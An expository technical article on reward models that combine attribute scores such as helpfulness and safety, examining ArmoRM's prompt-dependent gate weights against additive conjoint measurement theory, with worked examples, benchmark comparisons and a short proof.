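# Prompt-dependent attribute weights in reward models and what remains of additive measurement

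## Reward models, attributes and additive measurement

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response to a prompt. Developers train it on human preferences, so that responses people like better score higher, and then use the scores to train a chatbot. Many reward models output only a single number. Others first score each attribute of the response, such as helpfulness or safety, and then add up these attribute scores using weights. In some of these models, a small network called the gate sets the weights for each prompt based on its content. ArmoRM is the best-known example.

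Adding scores for unlike qualities, such as helpfulness and safety, raises an old question in measurement theory about what justifies the sum. Additive conjoint measurement, a theory that economists and mathematical psychologists developed in the 1960s, bases the justification on preferences alone. If a person trades one attribute against another consistently enough, those trade-offs define a scale for each attribute on which the size of a difference is meaningful. But the theory assumes that the trade-offs are fixed, and a gate changes them from prompt to prompt.

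### Learning a score from comparisons

The usual training data are simple. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it, and picks the better response. To turn such choices into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response is a logistic function of the difference in scores. For a prompt $x$ and responses $A$ and $B$,

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

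Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Zermelo, who used it in 1929 for the playing strengths of tournament players, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalized it in 1952.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the standard way to build the reward function $r$. A developer takes a trained language model and replaces the layer that predicts the next word with a linear map from the model's last internal state to one number. Training then adjusts the whole model, including the new map, to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

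The formula uses only the difference between two scores. If a quantity $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt is added to every score, it cancels, and the predicted probabilities don't change. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) therefore notes that a response with reward 4 to one prompt is not necessarily better than a response with reward 2 to another.

This fits the way people judge. Most raters can say which of two recipes better serves a request for a dinner recipe. It is much stranger to ask whether a good recipe is better than a good explanation of inflation, and preference data rarely contain an answer. Wang and colleagues had each rater score two responses to the same prompt in succession because their early analysis suggested that this improved calibration.

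The Bradley-Terry model makes one strong assumption, that the choices reflect a single ranking of the responses. Fang and colleagues give rock-paper-scissors as the standard example of its failure. If raters tend to prefer $A$ to $B$, $B$ to $C$ and $C$ to $A$, no scores can reproduce the pattern. Additive measurement needs the same kind of consistency, so neither can represent such a cycle.

### Attribute scores and fixed weights

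A record that a rater chose $A$ over $B$ does not include the reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the ideal reward as a weighted sum of quality dimensions and lists the problems that arise from training only on these choices.

A preference label does not show which dimension decided the choice. If the preferred responses in a dataset tend to share a feature, such as a polite tone, training may raise the weight of that feature for every prompt, including those where it is irrelevant.

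Separate ratings for separate attributes supply some of the missing information. HelpSteer2, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia, has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. At least three people rated every response from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict these five ratings directly, instead of predicting choices, and then combined three of the predictions into what they call a goodness score:

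$$\text{goodness} = 0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}.$$

Complexity and verbosity get no weight. Wang and colleagues picked these weights because they best separated the chosen from the rejected responses in RewardBench, a benchmark with one of each for every prompt. The goodness score then served as the reward in further training.

Fixed weights imply a fixed trade-off between attributes. With weights of 0.8 for correctness and 0.65 for helpfulness, one point of correctness makes up for about 1.23 points of helpfulness. This ratio is the same everywhere on the scale and for every prompt, whether it requests a poem or asks about tax law.

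Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943 in the HelpSteer2 ratings, so responses that are high on one and low on the other must be rare. Those are the responses that would show how people trade one attribute for the other, so the exact rate implied by the weights should not be given much significance. The weights were good enough to rank responses on a benchmark, but that does not make them a measurement of how much correctness matters.

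Linear scoring is still in use. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a linear Plackett-Luce model to features that describe each response against a rubric. Plackett-Luce extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. *CDRRM* (2026) instead generates the criteria for each prompt, so even the list of attributes can change from one prompt to the next.

### Order and intervals

Wang and colleagues describe their attribute ratings as ordinal scores, which means that only their order is meaningful. A 3 is better than a 2 and a 4 is better than a 3, but the two steps may not be equally large. The weighted sum treats them as equal, and this assumption can determine which response scores higher.

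Suppose responses $A$ and $B$ have equal coherence, so we can leave it out of the comparison. Response $A$ has helpfulness 4 and correctness 2, and response $B$ has 3 on both. $A$ gets $2.6 + 1.6 = 4.2$ and $B$ gets $1.95 + 2.4 = 4.35$, so $B$ wins. If we label the top level of helpfulness 5 instead of 4, every rater's ordering of helpfulness stays the same, but $A$ now gets $3.25 + 1.6 = 4.85$ and wins. If the ratings are only ordinal, the two codings are equally good, so the winner depends on an arbitrary choice of labels.

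An interval scale rules out such relabelling. It fixes everything except the zero and the unit, so ratios of differences are meaningful. The terms come from the psychologist Stevens's *On the theory of scales of measurement* (1946). With temperature, for example, the step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius equals the step from 20 to 30, and the two steps are still equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86.

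*Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, Bouyssou and Pirlot's introduction for specialists in decisions with multiple criteria, describes measuring length by laying copies of a standard rod end to end and counting how many it takes to match the object. Helpfulness can't be measured this way, because nobody can join two helpful answers to get one that is twice as helpful. Conjoint measurement can instead define intervals of helpfulness by using a step on another attribute as the measuring rod.

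### The additive representation

Describe a response by its levels on $n$ attributes, $A = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. An additive representation consists of one function $u_i$ for each attribute such that, for any two responses,

$$A \text{ is at least as good as } B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(b_i).$$

A strict preference for $A$ means that $A$ has a strictly larger sum. Each $u_i$ is a value function, which turns the level of one attribute into its contribution to the sum. The HelpSteer2 formula is the special case in which every value function is linear, $u_i(a_i) = w_i a_i$. The general form lets the step from 0 to 1 on an attribute count for more than the step from 3 to 4.

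Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (2013, first published in 1960) drew on a geometric result by Thomsen about three families of parallel lines in a plane. Luce and Tukey gave an algebraic treatment in 1964, and Fishburn and Roberts (1988), in *Unique Finite Conjoint Measurement*, credit the theory to both works. The core of the theory is a set of cancellation conditions, which are consistency conditions that preferences must satisfy to have an additive representation.

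Single cancellation, which many authors call independence, requires that a preference between two responses with the same level of one attribute stay the same when that shared level changes. For example, if a rater prefers the more helpful of two equally safe responses, the rater must still prefer it when both responses move to another common level of safety. Additive scores meet this condition because the safety term is the same in both sums and cancels.

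Double cancellation combines two comparisons. Let $a, b, c$ be levels of helpfulness and $l, m, n$ levels of safety, and write $\succsim$ for "at least as good as":

$$\text{if } (a,m) \succsim (b,l) \text{ and } (b,n) \succsim (c,m), \text{ then } (a,n) \succsim (c,l).$$

This holds because each premise can be written as an inequality between sums. When the two inequalities are added, the terms $u_H(b)$ and $u_S(m)$ appear on both sides and cancel, leaving the conclusion. In *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013) derive the version with exact ties instead of preferences, called the Thomsen condition.

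Preferences can look sensible and still break this rule. The table ranks nine responses from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), one for each combination of three levels of helpfulness and three of safety.

| | Safety $s_0$ | Safety $s_1$ | Safety $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness $h_0$ | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Helpfulness $h_1$ | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Helpfulness $h_2$ | 5 | 8 | 9 |

More helpfulness is better in every column and more safety is better in every row, so single cancellation holds. If the ranking were additive, however, the first helpfulness step would have to add more than the first safety step, because $(h_1,s_0)$ scores higher than $(h_0,s_1)$. The two safety steps together would have to add more than the two helpfulness steps, because $(h_0,s_2)$ scores higher than $(h_2,s_0)$. The second safety step would then add more than the second helpfulness step, and $(h_1,s_2)$ would score higher than $(h_2,s_1)$.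 In the table it scores lower, 7 to 8, so no choice of value functions for helpfulness and safety can produce this ranking.

Wakker (1991), in *Additive Representation for Equally Spaced Structures*, reports Debreu's finding that independence is the main condition needed when three or more attributes matter, while two attributes need an extra condition of the double-cancellation type. This strong form of independence requires that whenever two responses share a level on any one attribute, replacing that level in both with another common level leaves the preference between them unchanged, however much they differ elsewhere.

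### Solvability, the Archimedean condition and uniqueness

Cancellation conditions restrict the preferences people have. Two further conditions make sure that there is enough material to measure with.

Suppose two responses are equally safe, but one is barely helpful and the other very helpful, and a third response falls between them in preference. Solvability requires some intermediate level of helpfulness at which a response as safe as the first two would be exactly as good as the third. This is a demanding requirement for a five-point rating scale. It is more plausible for the output of a reward model such as HelpSteer2's, which can take any value between 0 and 4.

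An additive representation can exist without solvability, but solvability provides the ties to which the cancellation conditions apply. Abdellaoui and Gonzales construct cases with too few ties, where independence holds but no additive representation exists.

The Archimedean condition excludes infinitely large differences. It requires any series of equal steps in helpfulness that stays between two fixed responses to be finite. Otherwise, some response would need an infinite score. For a related reason, the theory doesn't cover a rater who places any gain in safety, however small, above every gain in helpfulness. Such a rater accepts no exact offsets between the two, and no additive representation fits when both attributes vary continuously.

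Additive measurement also assumes that every combination of attribute levels is available for comparison, including a response that is both very helpful and very unsafe. Abdellaoui and Gonzales note that imagining the combination can be enough. For attributes that rise and fall together, as helpfulness and correctness do in HelpSteer2, an experimenter would probably have to deliberately write many of the responses.

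When the conditions hold, the value functions exist and are nearly unique. If $u_1, \dots, u_n$ represent the preferences, any other additive representation has the form

$$v_i = \alpha u_i + \beta_i, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Each attribute has its own arbitrary zero, $\beta_i$, but all attributes share one unit, $\alpha$. Each attribute therefore has an interval scale, and the common unit lets us compare a step in helpfulness with a step in safety. Doubling the helpfulness function but not the safety function would change the trade-off between them, and therefore the preferences.

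Small sets of levels can leave the value functions much less tightly determined than this, which is why Fishburn and Roberts treat uniqueness on finite sets as a separate problem. Bouyssou and Pirlot point out that taking the exponential of an additive total gives a product that ranks everything in the same way. Preferences between responses therefore show that value can be written as a sum, but not that it "really" adds, and the intervals depend on writing it that way.

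The Bradley-Terry model derives intervals differently from conjoint measurement. It equates the difference between two responses' scores with the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other, so choice frequencies determine the sizes of differences, including their unit, provided that the logistic curve is right. Conjoint measurement requires no such curve, only data on which response a rater prefers and when two responses are tied. A tie corresponds to a choice probability of one half in the Bradley-Terry model.

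### How trade-offs create equal steps

Start with a response at helpfulness $h_0$ and safety $s_0$, and choose a safety step, from $s_0$ to $s_1$, to serve as the measuring rod. Now look for the helpfulness level $h_1$ that exactly offsets it:

$$(h_1, s_0) \sim (h_0, s_1), \quad\text{so}\quad u_H(h_1) - u_H(h_0) = u_S(s_1) - u_S(s_0).$$

Here $\sim$ means that the rater finds the two equally good. Next, start from $h_1$ and find the level $h_2$ that offsets the same safety step again:

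$$(h_2, s_0) \sim (h_1, s_1), \quad\text{so}\quad u_H(h_2) - u_H(h_1) = u_S(s_1) - u_S(s_0).$$

The right-hand sides are identical, so the step from $h_0$ to $h_1$ is exactly as large as the step from $h_1$ to $h_2$, and nobody had to judge the size of a step directly. Repeating the procedure gives what measurement theorists call a standard sequence, $h_0, h_1, h_2, h_3, \dots$, which is like equal rods laid end to end to measure length. A smaller safety step gives a finer sequence.

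The result may differ from the labels on a rating form. Suppose $h_0$, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the ratings 0, 1 and 3. Going from 1 to 3 is then worth as much as going from 0 to 1, but a weighted sum of the raw ratings overstates the step from 1 to 3 by a factor of two.

Double cancellation keeps the measurements consistent with each other. Suppose that $(h_0,s_2)$ is also tied with $(h_1,s_1)$, so the safety step from $s_1$ to $s_2$ is as large as the first one. Measuring helpfulness with either step should then give the same result, so the rater should find $(h_2,s_1)$ and $(h_1,s_2)$ equally good. If not, the size of a helpfulness step depends on which safety step we measure it with, and there is no single scale of helpfulness.

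All of this relies on the safety step being worth the same in both ties. The theory ensures this by representing each response only as a list of attribute levels and requiring the same two lists to always compare the same way. For a reward model, this means fixed additivity, where the sum of one set of value functions must reproduce the preferences in every prompt. The HelpSteer2 formula has that form, but a gate that changes the weights with the prompt does not.

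People's preferences may not have this additive form. A rater might give up three points of helpfulness for one point of safety when the prompt is about drug doses, but only one point when it is about a holiday itinerary. Even if that rater is consistent on each prompt, they could rank the same two combinations of attribute levels in opposite orders on the two prompts.

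## How a gate weights attributes by prompt

ArmoRM is designed to let the trade-offs between attributes vary by prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind HelpSteer2, argue in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that fixed weights are too rigid. They think safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer, and much less when someone wants help with a maths problem.

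The model was built in three steps. Linear regression produced 19 attribute scores, a correction removed the advantage those scores gave to wordy responses, and a gate then learned to weight the corrected scores for each prompt. The scores and the correction were final before the gate was trained.

### The attribute scores

The starting point was Llama-3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, in a version that other researchers had already trained as an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model. Wang and colleagues froze this backbone, so none of its parameters changed afterwards. When the backbone processes a prompt $x$ followed by a response $y$, its internal state at the last token (a word or part of a word) is a list of 4,096 numbers. Call this list $f(x,y)$. Each attribute score is a linear function of it, known as a head:

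$$r_i(x,y) = \theta_i^\top f(x,y), \qquad i = 1,\dots,19.$$

Linear regression fits the coefficients $\theta_i$ to absolute ratings of single responses, like those in HelpSteer2. The ratings come from eight datasets with about 585,000 examples in total.

| Source of the ratings | Attributes |
|---|---|
| HelpSteer | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
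| CodeUltraFeedback | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| BeaverTails | safety |
| Prometheus, Capybara, OpenOrca | one general quality score each |

The eighth dataset, on mathematics, adds ratings for UltraFeedback's instruction following. Several attributes overlap. Helpfulness appears twice, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept the overlapping attributes separate because the raters and their instructions differed. About 200 people in the United States rated HelpSteer, while GPT-4 rated UltraFeedback.

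The datasets also use different rating scales, so the team converted all of them linearly to a 0-to-1 range. Wang, Xiong and colleagues give the conversion for HelpSteer in *Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model*, the model card published with ArmoRM. Multiplying a score by 5 and subtracting 0.5 recovers the original 0-to-4 rating, so one rating point equals 0.2 on the new scale.

The scores share a range but measure different things. BeaverTails labels a response only as safe or unsafe, which became 1 and 0. A regression on such labels estimates something like the probability that a rater would call the response safe. A safety score of 0.5 therefore suggests doubt about the label, while a HelpSteer helpfulness score of 0.5 means a middling rating of 2. Weighing the two scores against each other means comparing a chance of being safe with a degree of helpfulness.

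ArmoRM reverses the order of conjoint measurement. Its rating forms fix the size of the steps on each attribute before the gate learns its weights from preference data. The gate can rescale a whole attribute, but it can't correct any unequal steps within it.

The heads take the prompt and the response together as input, so the same response can get different attribute scores after different prompts. A refusal might score high on safety after a question about poisons and low on helpfulness after a request for a recipe. The prompt thus affects the total through both the attribute scores and the gate weights, so the weights alone don't show its full effect.

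### The verbosity correction

Most of the 19 scores correlate strongly with verbosity. Any average of them with non-negative weights would probably favour wordy responses too. Wang and colleagues therefore subtract a multiple of the HelpSteer verbosity score from each attribute score:

$$r_i' = r_i - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verb}}.$$

Each penalty $\lambda_i$ is chosen so that the corrected score has no Spearman correlation with verbosity across the responses in UltraFeedback. Spearman correlation compares how two scores rank the responses. Suppose one response scores 0.2 higher than another on verbosity and 0.1 higher on helpfulness. With a penalty of 0.5, their corrected helpfulness scores are equal.

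The penalties are the same for every prompt, but the value of a longer answer depends on the prompt. Someone who asks for a detailed tutorial may be better served by more text, and in that case the correction lowers a score the response deserved. The correction removes an average association with length in one dataset, and that association reflects both unwanted padding and useful detail.

### The gate and its training

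The gate takes as input $f(x)$, the backbone's internal state at the last token of the prompt. Llama-3 processes text from left to right, so this state contains no information about the response. It also requires no extra computation, because the backbone already computes it before processing the response. If the prompt includes earlier turns of a conversation, the input covers those as well.

The gate itself is a small neural network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units each. It produces one number $z_i(x)$ per attribute, and a softmax function turns these numbers into gate weights:

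$$v_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{19} e^{z_j(x)}}, \qquad R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} v_i(x)\, r_i'(x,y).$$

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so increasing the weight on safety reduces the total weight on the other attributes. The exchange rate between two corrected attributes is $v_i/v_j = e^{z_i - z_j}$. If $z_i - z_j$ rises by 1 from one prompt to the next, a one-unit increase in attribute $i$ offsets a drop in attribute $j$ about 2.7 times as large as before.

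For a given prompt, the weights are constant, so the total is an ordinary weighted sum like HelpSteer2's. Some other models have gates that also take the response as input, so two answers to the same prompt can be weighted differently.

To train the gate, Wang and colleagues used about a million pairs of responses from ten preference datasets. The gate learns from these choices through the Bradley-Terry model, with a multiplier on the difference between the totals:

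$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[R(x,A) - R(x,B)]\big).$$

The multiplier $\beta$ is the same for all prompts. It starts at 100, and training adjusts it together with the gate. A multiplier is necessary because averages of scores between 0 and 1 tend to lie close together. A gap of 0.02 between two totals gives a predicted probability of 50.5% without the multiplier and 88% with $\beta = 100$.

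A pair of responses contains little information about the weights for its prompt. If $d_i$ is the chosen response's score on corrected attribute $i$ minus the rejected response's score, the recorded choice favours weights that make $\sum_i v_i(x)\,d_i$ positive, and many sets of weights do that. The 19 weights must sum to 1, which leaves 18 to determine, and a dataset may have only one or a few pairs for any given prompt. The weights for a single prompt therefore come largely from generalization across prompts with similar internal states. Two gates could predict the choices about equally well and still assign quite different weights.

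### Why the coefficient on verbosity can change sign

The gate weights apply to the corrected scores. To find what the model does with the original scores, substitute the correction into the total:

$$R = \sum_i v_i(x)\, r_i \;-\; \Big(\sum_i v_i(x)\,\lambda_i\Big)\, r_{\text{verb}}.$$

Every attribute other than verbosity keeps its gate weight as its coefficient. Verbosity has its own gate weight minus an average of all the penalties, weighted by the gate:

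$$c_{\text{verb}}(x) = v_{\text{verb}}(x) - \sum_i v_i(x)\,\lambda_i.$$

This coefficient is negative whenever the average penalty exceeds verbosity's own weight, even though the gate can output only positive weights.

Verbosity's coefficient can also be negative for one prompt and positive for another. Suppose the correction leaves the verbosity score unchanged and every other attribute has a penalty of 0.25. If verbosity gets a gate weight of 0.05, its coefficient is $0.05 - 0.95 \times 0.25 = -0.19$, and wordier responses score lower, other things being equal. If its weight is 0.30 on another prompt, the coefficient is $0.30 - 0.70 \times 0.25 = +0.13$, and wordier responses score higher.

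Applying the correction to verbosity as well makes a change of sign harder. The only penalty that removes the correlation of verbosity with itself is 1, which turns the corrected verbosity score into zero. What remains is

$$c_{\text{verb}}(x) = -\sum_{i \neq \text{verb}} v_i(x)\,\lambda_i.$$

If all the other penalties are positive, this cannot rise above zero. It changes sign only if some attribute has a negative penalty, because its score tends to fall as responses get wordier, and the gate gives that attribute enough weight on some prompts. This is possible, since Wang and colleagues describe most attributes, but not all, as correlated with verbosity. In this version, any gate weight on verbosity multiplies zero and only shrinks the rest of the total.

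The released model stores the whole correction as a matrix, and the entries of that matrix determine which version applies.

### Reading the weights as importance

The model card contains a worked example. Wang and colleagues took a random prompt from HelpSteer, which asks for synonyms of the word "beautiful", and printed the three coefficients on the uncorrected attribute scores with the largest absolute values:

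| Attribute | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Code complexity | 0.199 |
| Verbosity | −0.109 |
| Instruction following (UltraFeedback) | 0.079 |

The negative coefficient on verbosity makes sense, since a person who wants synonyms probably wants a short list. But the largest coefficient is on code complexity, and the prompt has nothing to do with code. That coefficient is nearly four times the weight of about 0.053 that each attribute would get if all were weighted equally.

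The arithmetic is correct, and the code on the model card checks that the coefficients, multiplied by the attribute scores, add up to the total. But the code-complexity label is doubtful here, because that head was trained only on ratings of programming answers. That training doesn't determine what the head's output means for a list of adjectives. The output may track how elaborate an answer is, or something that has no simple name.

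This weakens one of the main arguments for the design. Wang and colleagues wanted developers to be able to see why a response scored well. If 60% of a score came from length and 40% from helpfulness, for example, a developer could spot the bias and reduce the weight on length. A single-number reward model can't offer such an exact breakdown, but the breakdown is only informative when the attribute names still fit the prompt.

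The labels are more trustworthy on familiar material. For one response to the synonyms prompt, the HelpSteer heads predicted ratings of 2.8 for helpfulness and 2.9 for correctness, and the actual ratings were both 3. They predicted 1.4 for complexity and 1.3 for verbosity, and the actual ratings were both 2.

An attribute's effect on a comparison is its coefficient multiplied by the difference between the two responses' scores on that attribute. The coefficient alone therefore would not measure importance, even if the attribute's label were reliable. If code complexity has a coefficient of 0.2 and instruction following has one of 0.08, and two lists of synonyms differ by 0.02 on code complexity and 0.10 on instruction following, then code complexity contributes 0.004 to the gap in totals. Instruction following contributes 0.008, twice as much despite its smaller coefficient.

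Individual weights are also hard to interpret when heads overlap. If three heads give almost identical scores, weights of 0.3, 0 and 0 produce almost the same totals as 0.1 on each, so the preference data can't distinguish between the two sets of weights. A quality measured by several heads can therefore dominate the total but rank below a quality measured by one head, because its weight is split among several coefficients.

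That may have happened with the synonyms prompt. The two positive coefficients on the card account for only 0.28 of the gate's total weight of 1. The other 0.72 is spread over the 16 attributes the card doesn't print and verbosity before the correction. Many of those 16 describe general quality, including two versions of helpfulness and four overall scores, so together they could easily outweigh code complexity. Summing the weights of heads that measure similar things would give a better summary than listing the largest weights.

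### A reward direction for every prompt

The gate also complicates research on the inner workings of reward models. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for this research. Many of its tools rely on an ordinary reward model computing its score by projecting its internal state onto one fixed direction. A researcher can then test whether a concept such as agreement or formality points in the same direction.

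ArmoRM has no single direction of this kind. Let $c_i(x)$ be the coefficients on the uncorrected scores. The total is then

$$R(x,y) = \Big(\sum_i c_i(x)\,\theta_i\Big)^{\!\top} f(x,y),$$

and the sum in brackets, which is the reward direction, changes with the prompt. It always lies in the space that the 19 heads span, a small part of the 4,096 dimensions available. Compared with the Bradley-Terry model, ArmoRM gains the ability to change direction between prompts, but it has far fewer directions to choose from on any one of them.

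Nadaf's library uses the mean of the 19 head directions by default, but it can also return each direction separately. The mean gives every attribute equal weight and includes no verbosity correction, so an analysis based on it describes a fixed-weight model that shares ArmoRM's heads.

This affects how to read the library's results. Nadaf extracted directions for six concepts and measured the cosine between each one and the reward direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The cosine reached 0.34 in Skywork-Reward, a model with a single score, but never exceeded 0.08 in ArmoRM. Nadaf concludes that ArmoRM's reward doesn't align cleanly with any one concept. However, if the comparison used the mean reward direction, a concept could align well with the reward on some prompts and still have a low cosine with the mean.

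Nadaf also found that the layer at which the difference in reward between a better and a worse response emerged varied much more in ArmoRM than in Skywork, and attributed this to ArmoRM's use of several attributes and a gate. The gate can't be the cause if the measurements used the mean direction, because that direction is the same for every prompt.

The directions for four quality dimensions in ArmoRM had cosines between 0.34 and 0.95, so the attributes overlap and all point at least partly the same way. This is unsurprising because earlier training rewarded the backbone for finding a single scale from worse to better.

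### Whether the gate improves predictions

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone. This was a strong result at the time, close to the 89.3 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer2's 340-billion-parameter reward model, which has more than 40 times as many parameters as ArmoRM.

The 5.4-point improvement can't be attributed to the gate alone, because ArmoRM differs from the Bradley-Terry model in other ways too. It has 19 heads trained on absolute ratings, a verbosity correction and additional preference data, including 80,000 mathematical reasoning pairs. Any of these could have raised the score. The gains were largest on reasoning and hard chat questions, while the score for ordinary chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9.

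A clean test of the gate would replace it with 19 constants, fitted to the choices in the same training pairs, and leave the heads and the correction unchanged. Wang and colleagues don't report this test.

The nearest comparison comes from a later model, SMORM. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single Bradley-Terry score and a set of attribute scores together on a shared backbone. The backbone kept learning during this stage, unlike ArmoRM's. They evaluated the attribute scores once with equal weights and once with an ArmoRM-style gate. Both 7-billion-parameter versions used the same base model and data.

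| RewardBench accuracy (%) | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, Llama-3 8B | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 84.7 |
| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 90.8 |
| SMORM 7B, equal weights | 94.4 | 61.8 | 83.6 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
| SMORM 7B, gate | 95.0 | 80.5 | 91.6 | 89.0 | 89.0 |

The averages in the table cover four categories. The overall scores of 89.0 and 83.6 for the first two models also include a fifth category, a collection of older test sets, at half weight.

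Replacing equal weights with the gate raises SMORM's average by about 9 points, and most of the increase comes from the hard chat questions. But Zhang and colleagues don't present this as a test of the gate, and equal weights are a weak baseline because they count verbosity as much as correctness, so a response can score higher just for being longer. Well-chosen fixed weights would probably produce some of the same gain. The comparison suggests that learned weights help a great deal, but we can't tell from it how much they need to change with the prompt.

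In Zhang and colleagues' own comparison, a gated SMORM with 8 billion parameters matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 with about one sixteenth as much training data. The comparison lists 93.7 for HelpSteer2's 340-billion-parameter model because the numbers in that row are shifted by one column. The correct average is 92.0, which is still the highest of the five models, and that model uses fixed weights. A much larger backbone can evidently make up for the lack of a gate.

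Huang, Zhao and colleagues provide evidence from a different setting in *Focal Reward* (2026). They train language models with rubrics, lists of criteria suited to a particular question. A judge model scores each response on every criterion, and a weighted sum of the scores determines the reward. In one condition, all criteria have equal weight. In another, GPT-4o reads the question and its rubric before training and assigns the weights.

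Both conditions used the same rubrics and judge, so the difference between their scores isolates the effect of the weights better than the RewardBench results do. Across six benchmarks, question-specific weights changed the average score by only −0.24, +0.63 and +0.89 points for the three language models that Huang and colleagues trained. One reason to expect a small effect here is that the criteria already differ from question to question, so a sum with equal weights also adapts to the prompt. ArmoRM uses the same 19 attributes for every prompt, so it can adapt the sum only by changing the weights.

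Huang and colleagues' method also changes the weights during training. It lowers the weight of criteria that the best current responses already satisfy and raises the weight of the others. When prompted to pretend to be Tong Chi Ming, a man living in the UK, the model often described him instead of speaking as him, and the method raised the weight on the first-person criterion from 37.5% to 78.2%. The method's average scores were 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than those of the best fixed scheme.

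Weights of this kind depend on the sampled responses as well as the prompt, so the trade-off can change while the prompt stays the same. They are also a training device, so a weight of 78.2% on speaking in the first person reflects how often the model was failing to do so at that moment. It doesn't imply that any rater thinks speaking in the first person makes up 78.2% of a good answer.

### Other models with prompt-only gates

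Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, replaced ArmoRM's single number per attribute with a distribution. The resulting model, QRM, has the same 19 attributes, a frozen backbone from the same source and a gate that reads only the prompt. For each attribute it predicts 19 quantiles, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and so represents how far ratings of similar responses might spread. The gate combines them quantile by quantile:

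$$Q_{\text{total}}(\tau) = \sum_i v_i(x)\, Q_i(\tau).$$

The 10th percentile of the total, for instance, is the weighted sum of the 10th percentiles of all attributes. Dorka calls the result a mixture distribution, but averaging quantiles is a different operation. Suppose one attribute is certain to score 0 and another 1, and each has a weight of one half. A mixture would put half its probability on 0 and half on 1, but the formula puts all of it on 0.5. The spread of the total therefore reflects uncertainty within each attribute but not disagreement between attributes.

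QRM ranks responses by the mean of its combined distribution, which equals the weighted sum of the attribute means. For ranking, it therefore has the same additive form as ArmoRM, with somewhat different attribute scores. QRM scored 91.2 on the four main RewardBench categories, and ArmoRM scored 90.8. Both models have a gate, so the difference is evidence about the regression rather than the weighting.

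Dorka also trained a chatbot with a second reward that exponentially penalizes the low end of the distribution to discourage very bad responses. The penalty acts on the combined quantiles, so this reward is in general no longer a sum of separate contributions from the attributes.

*Mecellem Models* (Uğur, Göksu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same architecture to a specialist field with Muhakim, a reward model for Turkish legal text. Muhakim scores answers on five attributes: statute references, legal accuracy, case-law references, linguistic coherence and depth of coverage. Its gate takes the prompt as input and outputs positive weights that sum to 1, and a further training stage reduces the effect of length. Changing the weights by prompt makes sense in law because a question about regulations may depend on citing the right statute, while a question about precedent needs the right court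 decisions.

Uğur and colleagues used Muhakim to compare language models on 116 legal questions. They included the first 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 tokens of a reference text with each question to measure how much the extra context helped. The excerpt was part of the user's message, which the gate takes as input, so the gate could weight the attributes differently for each of the five versions of a question. If a model's total is higher on the 100-token version than on the 5-token version, the cause may be better answers or a change in the weights. Comparisons between language models on the same version of a question avoid this ambiguity because their answers are scored with the same weights.

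## Why changing weights rule out one additive scale for all prompts

On any single prompt, a model like ArmoRM ranks responses by a weighted sum. On another prompt with different weights, however, it may rank the same two combinations of attribute levels in the opposite order.

Suppose attribute scores run from 1 to 5. Response P scores 5 on helpfulness and 2 on safety, and response Q scores 3 on helpfulness and 4 on safety. For a question about household chemicals, the gate weights helpfulness at 0.2 and safety at 0.8. For a request for a short story, it swaps the two weights.

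| Prompt | Total for P (5, 2) | Total for Q (3, 4) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | 1.0 + 1.6 = 2.6 | 0.6 + 3.2 = 3.8 | Q |
| Short story | 4.0 + 0.4 = 4.4 | 2.4 + 0.8 = 3.2 | P |

The texts would differ between the two prompts, but P and Q stand for the texts' attribute levels, which are all that an additive representation uses.

### The proof

Write $\succsim_x$ for "at least as good as" in prompt $x$. Fixed additivity requires functions $u_1, \dots, u_n$ such that, for every prompt $x$ and any responses $A$ and $B$,

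$$A \succsim_x B \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(a_i) \;\ge\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(b_i).$$

The prompt appears on the left-hand side but not on the right. Now apply this to P and Q. Because Q wins on the chemicals question,

$$u_H(3) + u_S(4) > u_H(5) + u_S(2).$$

Because P wins on the short story,

$$u_H(3) + u_S(4) < u_H(5) + u_S(2).$$

Both inequalities compare the same two numbers, but in opposite directions, so they can't both be true. Nonlinear value functions don't remove the contradiction, because the argument doesn't depend on linearity.

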